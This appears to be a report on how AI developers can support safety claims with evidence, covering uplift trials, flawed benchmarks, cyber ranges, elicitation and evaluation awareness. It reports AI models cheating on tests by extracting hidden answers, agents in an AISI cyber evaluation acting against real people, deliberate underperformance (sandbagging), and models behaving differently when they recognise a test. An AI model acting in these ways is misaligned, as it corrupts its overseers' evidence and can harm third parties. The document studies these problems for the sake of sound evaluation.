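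Doctors use non-inferiority trials to find out whether a lighter treatment is good enough. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which applies the same kind of test to an AI model, describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The measured difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. This was within the 8-point margin the researchers had set, so they could claim that the lighter treatment was not meaningfully worse.

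A developer could design an uplift study in the same way. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without the model and the model makes no difference. The developer would need about 300 people in each group to show with 80% power that the model adds less than 5 percentage points to the success rate, and nearly 1,900 to show that it adds less than 2. Showing that a small risk is absent takes many participants, which is probably one reason developers seldom claim it in these terms.

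A developer should choose its margin before it sees its results, because afterwards it can always choose one just wide enough to contain its interval. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, used a 2-point margin that its researchers fixed before they saw the data. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) relaxes this rule by developing methods that stay valid when the margin depends on the data. These would let a developer report the smallest margin its data can support. The regulator would still have to decide how small the margin must be, preferably before seeing the report.

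Equivalence tests also help with very large samples, where the ordinary test can give a statistically significant result for an effect too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own workings, had more than 11,000 paired trials. Even a negligible effect would have been significant, so the paper reported how tightly the data bounded the effect instead.

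### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public trial of AI uplift in laboratory work relevant to weapons. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used harmless materials to model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

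The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

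The interval is this wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had also overestimated success, at 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%, so it would probably have missed an effect of that size. The number of people a trial needs depends on a guess about the success rate, and here the guess was about three times the actual rate.

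The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. (The earlier interval has the same upper end but comes from a different calculation.) For the three core tasks alone, the estimate was 1.32. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Most of these results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the main result was uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

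The trial supports some safety claims much better than others:

| Claim about mid-2025 models | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|
| Most novices with AI help could not complete the core tasks in eight weeks | Yes. Only 4 of 77 did, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 13% |
| AI help did not add 20 percentage points to the success rate | Yes. The interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points |
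| AI help did not double the success rate | No. The interval for the ratio extends to 2.62 |
| AI help gave novices no uplift | No. The pooled analysis suggests that it probably gave some |

The middle two rows show how much depends on the way a developer states its margin. The same data could pass a test with a margin of 10 percentage points and fail one with a margin of "less than double". When the starting rate is low, a margin in points sounds strict but permits a large relative increase. If thousands of people might attempt a task, doubling a 5% success rate adds many successes. A developer should therefore have to justify the form of its margin as well as the size.

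The trial is also weak evidence about real attackers. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. They had four hours of training in how to use AI models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Someone with stronger motives might get more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

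The models are also old. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. When the results came out in February 2026, the researchers were already citing documents on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer releasing a newer model can use the trial as a baseline, but it would need new evidence to claim that its model gives novices little help.

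### Fixing the plan in advance

The more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is to find a difference by luck. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. One common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Hong and colleagues made no such correction for their four secondary outcomes, on the grounds that each task was a separate skill. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of the internet group. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect, was 0.025. Correcting for four outcomes would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant.

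The researchers were probably right to leave the correction out of a safety study. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real dangers easier to miss, and missing a danger is usually the worse mistake. Selective reporting is a bigger worry, because a developer could run 20 tests and report only the 15 that found no problems.

Preregistration makes this harder to hide. Researchers publish their main outcome and analysis methods before they see the results, so readers can compare the plan with the report. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it started and a detailed analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. They later replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small counts and, after the sessions had ended, lowered the amount of virus that counted as success. Because they disclosed both changes and made them before learning who was in which group,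 readers can judge whether the changes were reasonable.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) turns much of this into a 33-item checklist. Researchers should preregister the study, name a single primary outcome, calculate the sample size from a power analysis and consider equivalence testing when they expect little or no effect. The abstract should state whether the trial tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence. Hong and colleagues, who published before the guidelines, named their superiority design only in the methods section. They conclude in the abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, which is closer to the conclusion of a non-inferiority trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* provisionally recommends that reports of uplift studies make clear what the experiment did and did not have the power to show.

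For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could set bad precedents for a young field. That is sensible when a company claims that its product makes people more productive, but it could do harm if developers applied it mechanically to safety studies. There, a false positive means restricting a harmless model, while a false negative may mean releasing a dangerous one. Under the stricter threshold, a developer could dismiss evidence of dangerous uplift with a p-value of 0.01 as merely suggestive. It would also need about 740 people per group, instead of 435, to detect the rise from 5% to 10%. The strict threshold would make more sense for the developer's own claim that uplift is below the margin. The guidelines come from a workshop paper, which acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether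 following them improves research.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot project whose researchers tried out their protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies. They preferred to describe in detail how people work with the model, partly because nobody was yet using the results for "go/no-go" decisions. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports the case for description, since its records of progress through each step were more informative than the nine successes on the main outcome. But a signatory to the Code does face a go/no-go decision before each release. A descriptive study can help the signatory work out how an attacker might use the model, but to claim that the uplift is small, the signatory will need an interval narrow enough to show that.

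## Do the tests measure the risk they are said to measure?

A narrow confidence interval helps support a safety claim only if the test measures the risk the claim is about. The company with 40 hacking tasks could add 3,000 more, see the model fail them all and put its success rate on such tasks below 0.1%. But if the tasks have little in common with attacks on real networks, this result would not strengthen the claim that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.

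### From a test score to a harm

Suppose the company concludes from the 40 failures that releasing its model won't lead to a serious attack on a hospital network. That inference takes four steps, each with its own assumption.

| Step | What the company assumes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to performance on the test | The tasks were solvable and the grading was correct | The grading software rejects a solution that works |
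| From performance on the test to an ability | The tasks call for the skills that make up hacking, and for little else | The model can break in, but it gives its answer in the wrong format |
| From ability in the test to ability in real conditions | Real networks, tools and time limits resemble those in the test | An attacker runs the model for weeks instead of an hour |
| From ability in real conditions to harm | The company knows who would attack, how, and what would stop them | Attackers use the model to deceive hospital staff, which no task covered |

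The first step concerns internal validity, the second construct validity and the third external validity. For the fourth, the company needs a threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends specifying the attacker, the weakness, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact.

Errors at these steps can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Overstated ability is the worry in an advertisement, but understated ability is the worry when the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A model's failure on a broken task that nobody could solve would then count as evidence of safety.

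Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat construct validity as a matter of degree: a benchmark score can provide strong or weak evidence about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for traits such as personality that they couldn't observe directly. They developed several partial checks:

- Content validity: the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability.
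- Predictive validity: the score predicts later performance.
- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other tests of the same ability.
- Discriminant validity: the score does not agree equally well with tests of different abilities.

For example, if the company's hacking score rose and fell with scores on an instruction-following test, the hacking tasks might mostly measure whether models follow instructions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Predictive validity overlaps with what the Code calls external validity, since both concern what happens outside the test.

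*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers mostly equate rigour with the correct use of mathematical, statistical and computational methods. It proposes other kinds of rigour as well, including conceptual rigour, which requires a clear account of what is being studied, and interpretative rigour, which requires that the evidence support the conclusions.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

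Bean and colleagues also checked how often benchmark makers attend to any of this. They ran a keyword search of 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, almost all from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 candidates. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and assessed the final 445.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because they target qualities, such as "harmlessness", that have no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

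How benchmark makers choose questions can also limit what a score means. In 12.3% of cases, they relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so the examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

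These figures describe published academic benchmarks, most of which don't concern dangerous abilities, and the reviewers agreed only moderately when two assessed the same article. The tests in a developer's Model Report could be better, since developers have more money, or worse, since many of the tests have never been peer reviewed. The review is still a reason not to take a benchmark's name as evidence of what it measures. The review's checklist is also easy to apply to safety testing. Developers should define the ability and say what the definition leaves out, separately measure incidental skills such as formatting, and sample tasks from a defined range.

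### Faults in well-known tests

SWE-bench Verified uses 500 problems to test whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) linked such problems to a safety decision by describing the ability to complete software engineering tasks as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities.

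Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and at least 59.4% of them had serious faults. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

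The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because they were hard for o3. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The apparent limit to the models' ability could therefore have come mostly from the test itself.

The audit also found signs that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not, along with the later software version that introduced it.

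Prior exposure raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, so the two faults partly cancel out. Nobody can tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. OpenAI acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

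Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a largely private benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems that Epoch corrected and 12 that it removed. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 hardest problems.

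Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. A claim that one model is better than another would therefore probably still hold, but a claim that a model scores below a fixed level might not. This matters for the Code because its risk tiers are fixed levels. If a company had set a tier at a score of 50% and its model scored 45%, correcting the questions could raise the score above 50% without any change in the model.

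Coding and mathematics benchmarks don't measure catastrophic risk directly, but there is little reason to expect fewer faults in tests of dangerous abilities. Developers also have good reasons to keep those tests secret, so fewer outsiders can find the faults. The tasks that most need checking are the ones no model has solved, which for the company's "0 of 40" means all 40. The company could ask a skilled person to solve each task with the same instructions and tools as the model, then run the solution through the same grading software to check whether it passes.

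### When the scoring rule decides the result

Even with sound tasks, testers have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, faced this problem when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

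| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Estimate outside the test's reliable range |

The 11.3-hour figure would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* observed. The 270-hour figure would mean Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

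None of these scoring rules is right for every claim. Counting cheating as failure can understate ability, because a model that takes a shortcut may never attempt the honest solution. Counting it as success assumes that similar shortcuts exist in real work, where there is usually no hidden answer to find. Excluding those attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

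The right rule also depends on the risk. If the claim is about software engineering, reading a hidden answer shouldn't count. If it is about hacking, an unplanned way into the network may be what an attacker wants, unless it exists only because of a fault in the test. The problem also arises outside METR. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that all five models it checked tried to get round the rules of its cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

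METR still concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That conclusion may well be correct, but the time-horizon test did little to support it. A developer in this position should report the result under every plausible rule, as METR did. Unless all of the results lead to the same release decision, the developer needs to close the loopholes and run the test again, or rest its claim on other evidence.

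### What a simulated network can show about real ones

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours to finish. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average.

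The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model paid no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already gained access, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The model failed a second range, which simulates industrial control systems. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and so was never tested on that skill. A developer that reported only "failed the industrial range" would have made a mistake of construct validity, and the model would have seemed safer than the evidence justified.

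AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported that the range took five months to build, that a review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found no complete route to the target, and that AISI expected no public model to succeed in 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gave the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

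With 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above about 78%. For a claim about company networks in general, though, it is a sample of one network. How far the result carries over depends on how that network differs from others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out AISI's caveats, and these do not all point the same way:

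| Condition in the test | Likely effect compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No security team responding to the intrusion | Easier than attacking a well-defended organisation |
| Some protection switched off and recent security updates missing | Easier than attacking a fully protected network |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled | Easier than using the public version of the model |
| No old, neglected systems | Probably harder than attacking many real organisations |
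| No human expert guiding the model, and a limited budget | Harder than it would be for a skilled, well-funded attacker |
| No cloud services | Unclear, since most organisations rely on them |

A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. This flaw in internal validity changes what the result can support. The test is evidence of what the models can do from a foothold inside the network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could gain one.

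According to the NCSC's Peter Haigh, the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports him saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence of danger to organisations with weaker security and no one monitoring their networks, but weak evidence about those with a good security team. A developer could not use the test's lack of a security team to argue that its model is safe, since many potential victims don't have one either.

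### What a developer could show

A developer could start by saying where it expects the result to hold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to name the population, task, setting and AI system to which their findings apply, and the further evidence that would extend them. For a cyber test, the developer would say what kind of network, attacker and starting position the test range represents. It could then list the differences from real conditions, as the Code suggests, and say whether each one probably made the test easier or harder, so that the AI Office doesn't have to guess.

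Tests would be more convincing if they varied the important conditions and measured the effect. AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. A developer could likewise test with and without a security team, or with larger and smaller budgets. In the April test, performance was still improving at the largest budget AISI allowed. When results depend on a condition in this way, a single score is a poor guide to what an attacker with more money could achieve.

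Developers can also compare results from a range with results on real systems whose owners have agreed to the test. AISI tried several models on its own staging environment, a test version of its systems with the same defences as the live ones, and every model found weaknesses worth fixing. The UK government has also tried models in its own cyber defence, partly because, as DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains, tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding. A range has some predictive validity if models that score higher on it also find more weaknesses in real systems. Otherwise, the developer should stop using it to support claims about the real world.

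Expert opinion that a test is realistic or hard deserves less weight. The well-qualified people who reviewed Zero Energy missed both the configuration error and the routes that the models found.

### Are realistic tests too costly or too dangerous?

Developers can reasonably object that all this takes a lot of resources. Zero Energy took months of work by AISI, an outside security company and the NCSC. OpenAI says that having experts write and grade original tasks is resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

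Most of the cost, however, comes from building the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and GPT-6 Astra's $429, so a dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000. Several developers could share a range and split the cost of building it, provided they kept its details out of their training data. Checking tests is also getting cheaper, because models can now find many of the faults, as they did for OpenAI and Epoch. Cost gives a company that trains the most capable models little reason to have no realistic test, though it is a reason to build a few good tests instead of many poor ones.

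The objection about danger is stronger. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AISI gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went well beyond the task and used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests.

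That incident is an argument against connecting tests to the outside world. A test can have realistic defences without such a connection, and AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. But a real attacker could look things up and download tools, so the developer would have to record the missing connection as a reason the test may understate the risk. Hong and colleagues made a similar compromise in their biology trial by using harmless materials, which left a gap between the tasks and making an actual weapon.

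For some risks, no acceptable test closely reproduces the real situation. A developer can't try to manipulate a national election to find out whether its model could. It can measure parts of the process, such as how much a conversation changes a volunteer's opinion, but it must make assumptions about the rest. In a safety claim, those assumptions should be cautious. For example, a developer that hasn't tested whether a security team would stop its model shouldn't assume that one would.

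Cautious assumptions at every step can make the estimated risk far too high, and a developer might restrict a harmless model as a result. But the developer is usually best placed to replace an assumption with a measurement, and it has a reason to test a step if it must assume the worst until it does. A realistic test can only weaken its case for release if it is allowed to assume the best.

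## How can a developer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards hold?

If the model had solved even one sound task among the company's 40 hacking tasks, the company could not have claimed that the model was unable to hack. Its failure on all 40 is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have deliberately underperformed. The testers may also have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Researchers call it under-elicitation when a test fails to bring out an ability that the model has.

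One jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but a red team that finds none may not be very good. Whether the test is for a dangerous ability or a safeguard, poor testing gives the developer the result it hopes for. A company that wants to advertise its model will keep adjusting the prompts until the score stops rising, but it has much less reason to work that hard on a hacking test it hopes the model will fail.

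*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that poor elicitation often leads developers to underestimate their models. As an example of a missing argument, it cites Anthropic's decision to rule out dangerous cyber abilities in Claude Opus 4 without making clear what result would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic ruled them out even though it reported that the model had solved the only easy network challenge and one of three medium ones, and had generally done better on three simulated ranges than an older model that had passed two of them.

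### What Appendix 3.2 requires

Appendix 3.2 of the Safety and Security chapter, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. It has four parts:

| Requirement | What it would mean for the company's hacking tests |
|---|---|
| Minimise the risk of under-elicitation | Try different prompts, tools and budgets, and keep whatever improves the model's performance |
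| Minimise the risk of deception by the model | Check whether the model is underperforming on purpose (sandbagging) |
| Match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers | If a criminal group could build attack software around the model, do the same |
| Match the expected context of use | If customers will run the model as a coding agent, test it as one |

The expected context includes products that the signatory is planning or considering. It also includes products already built on similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out that people will use its own model in the same way. A company therefore can't test its model only in a chat window when rival models are already used as agents.

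The requirement that elicitation match what misusers could do is easier to weaken, because it depends on risk scenarios that signatories write themselves. A company whose scenario involves a lone amateur has to do much less elicitation than one whose scenario involves a well-funded gang, so the AI Office would need to assess the scenario before assessing the test.

### What tools, time and training add

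A model with a command line can try an attack, read the error message and correct its mistake, whereas a model without tools can only describe the attack. Developers usually supply tools through scaffolding, software that runs the model in a loop and stores its notes. A test without tools therefore sets only a lower bound on the model's ability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares the published safety practices of nine developers, reports that Meta ran sensitive chemical and biological tests without external tools and treated the results as a lower bound.

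**Computing time.** Testers can let the model reason for longer or give it more attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 72% chance of solving the task within 12 attempts, the number OpenAI allowed GPT-5.5 on its hacking challenges. Whether 12 attempts are realistic depends on the attack. A criminal searching a copy of the software for flaws can try thousands of times, but someone inside a monitored network may get only one chance.

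Longer reasoning usually improves a model's performance, but not always. The index reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests in Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, than without it. A developer that tested the model only in Deep Think would have underestimated its cyber ability.

Fine-tuning, or further training, can remove a model's habit of refusing, which produces a "helpful-only" version. Testers can also fine-tune the model on examples of the task, so that it learns the format and uses skills it would not otherwise show.

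Task training is especially relevant when a developer has tried to train an ability out of the model. According to the index, Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. If a few hundred examples restored such an ability, the developer's training probably suppressed it without removing it. With enough examples, though, testers would be teaching the model something new. Their result would then overstate the danger from users who cannot retrain the model, but it would still be relevant if someone might steal the model or the developer planned to make it downloadable.

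### One model, twelve scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that players have to work out without instructions. The games are harmless, but GPT-6 Astra's results show how much a score can depend on elicitation. When the model launched in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported its scores with two harnesses (scaffolding for running tests). The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories.

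| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing how the model kept its working memory added 36 points, whereas the last increase in effort with the Standard harness added just 3.4. Testers who used only that harness could easily have concluded that the model was near its limit. A developer therefore can't show that it has exhausted a model's ability by increasing one resource until the score levels off. The 99.9% run with the better setup also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

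Suppose the games measured a dangerous ability and the company had set a risk tier at 80%. The model would score below the tier with the Standard harness and above it with the Provider Adapter. To claim that the model lacked the ability, the company would have to use the higher score, because an attacker will choose whichever setup works and the features a developer builds for its own model are part of the expected context of use.

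Astra's lower score is better for comparing models. News reports widely set its 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it made the same mistake and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup that let it write and run its own code, and warned that those results reflect the model and its tools together. Testing them together makes it harder to compare the model's intelligence with a person's, but it helps in a safety test because an attacker would have the tools too.

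The more setups a developer tries, the more likely it is that one gets the highest score by luck, so the gap between 98.4% and 99.9% may mean little. Keeping the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score, as the International Network advises, removes most of this bias.

### How much developers disclose

Readers can judge elicitation only if the developer describes it. In the December 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published reports with Appendix 3.2. It entered "Not Mentioned" for the elicitation methods of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods, in varying detail. OpenAI, for example, stated that it had used custom training, scaffolding and prompting on GPT-5 "where relevant", but did not specify which evaluations that covered.

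The institute's July 2026 edition added Mistral and looked at newer models:

| Developer | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | More computing time, tools, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI | More computing time, tools, versions that refuse less, open-ended probing by outside researchers |
| Google DeepMind | More computing time, tools, repeated prompting |
| Meta | More computing time, tools, management of long histories, helpful-only versions |
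| xAI | Versions with safeguards removed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None |

Five of nine developers now disclose something, up from three of eight. Meta accounts for much of the improvement, although it refused to sign the Code. Mistral signed but has no entry. These are public documents, and a signatory may give the AI Office more detail in its Model Report, if it has a model that needs one.

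None of the nine entries mentions training a model on a dangerous task to see how well it could do, although Appendix 3.2 gives fine-tuning as an example of elicitation. The Future of Life Institute had to take most of its information on Google DeepMind from a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro.

The index grades how clearly a company explains its elicitation. A full entry doesn't prove that the testing was good, but it lets critics question specific choices. For example, the conditions listed for Anthropic's cyber tests of Opus 4.7 include "no thinking", default effort, and a tool that let the model reason between steps. Anthropic could show whether those settings lowered the score by repeating the tests with extended reasoning.

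### When the model recognises the test

Better tools and longer budgets won't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. Only acting on it changes the result, but mentioning it is the easiest to observe.

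A model that acts on its awareness of being tested can distort the evidence for several safety claims and look safer than it is. It may refuse more requests, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are. It may also avoid misconduct that it would commit in real work, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities.

There is some evidence that this happens. The same paper cites studies that link models' unprompted mentions of testing to more refusals and inflated safety scores. That link alone may not mean that awareness causes refusals, since the most obviously artificial prompts may also be the ones a model would refuse anyway. But experiments that altered the internal activity associated with awareness also changed how often models complied with harmful requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that the effect varies in size and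 direction between models. In one study of openly available reasoning models, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. A developer therefore needs to measure the effect in its own model.

Training can make models more likely to recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The figures come from different tests, so they don't establish a trend, but 41.1% is high enough to cast doubt on a test result that shows no problems.

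Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 trials but remarks in 400 of them that it is probably being tested. If the developer sets those 400 aside, the upper bound on the rate of misconduct rises from 0.3% to 0.5%, which is tolerable. But if the model also recognised the test in the other 600 without mentioning it, the developer may have no trials that show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

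In system cards, the safety reports published with their models, developers mostly measure how often a model mentions being in a test. Typically, another AI model reads the tested model's written reasoning and counts these remarks. The count can fall because the model has become less aware of tests or because it has stopped mentioning them. In a passage quoted by *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by the company's measure, but acknowledged that the new model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

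OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar limitation. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to stress that it counts only the reasoning about grading or monitoring that Astra writes down. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra could underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to. An absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than for Sol. However, this doesn't show that Astra underperforms on its own initiative, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

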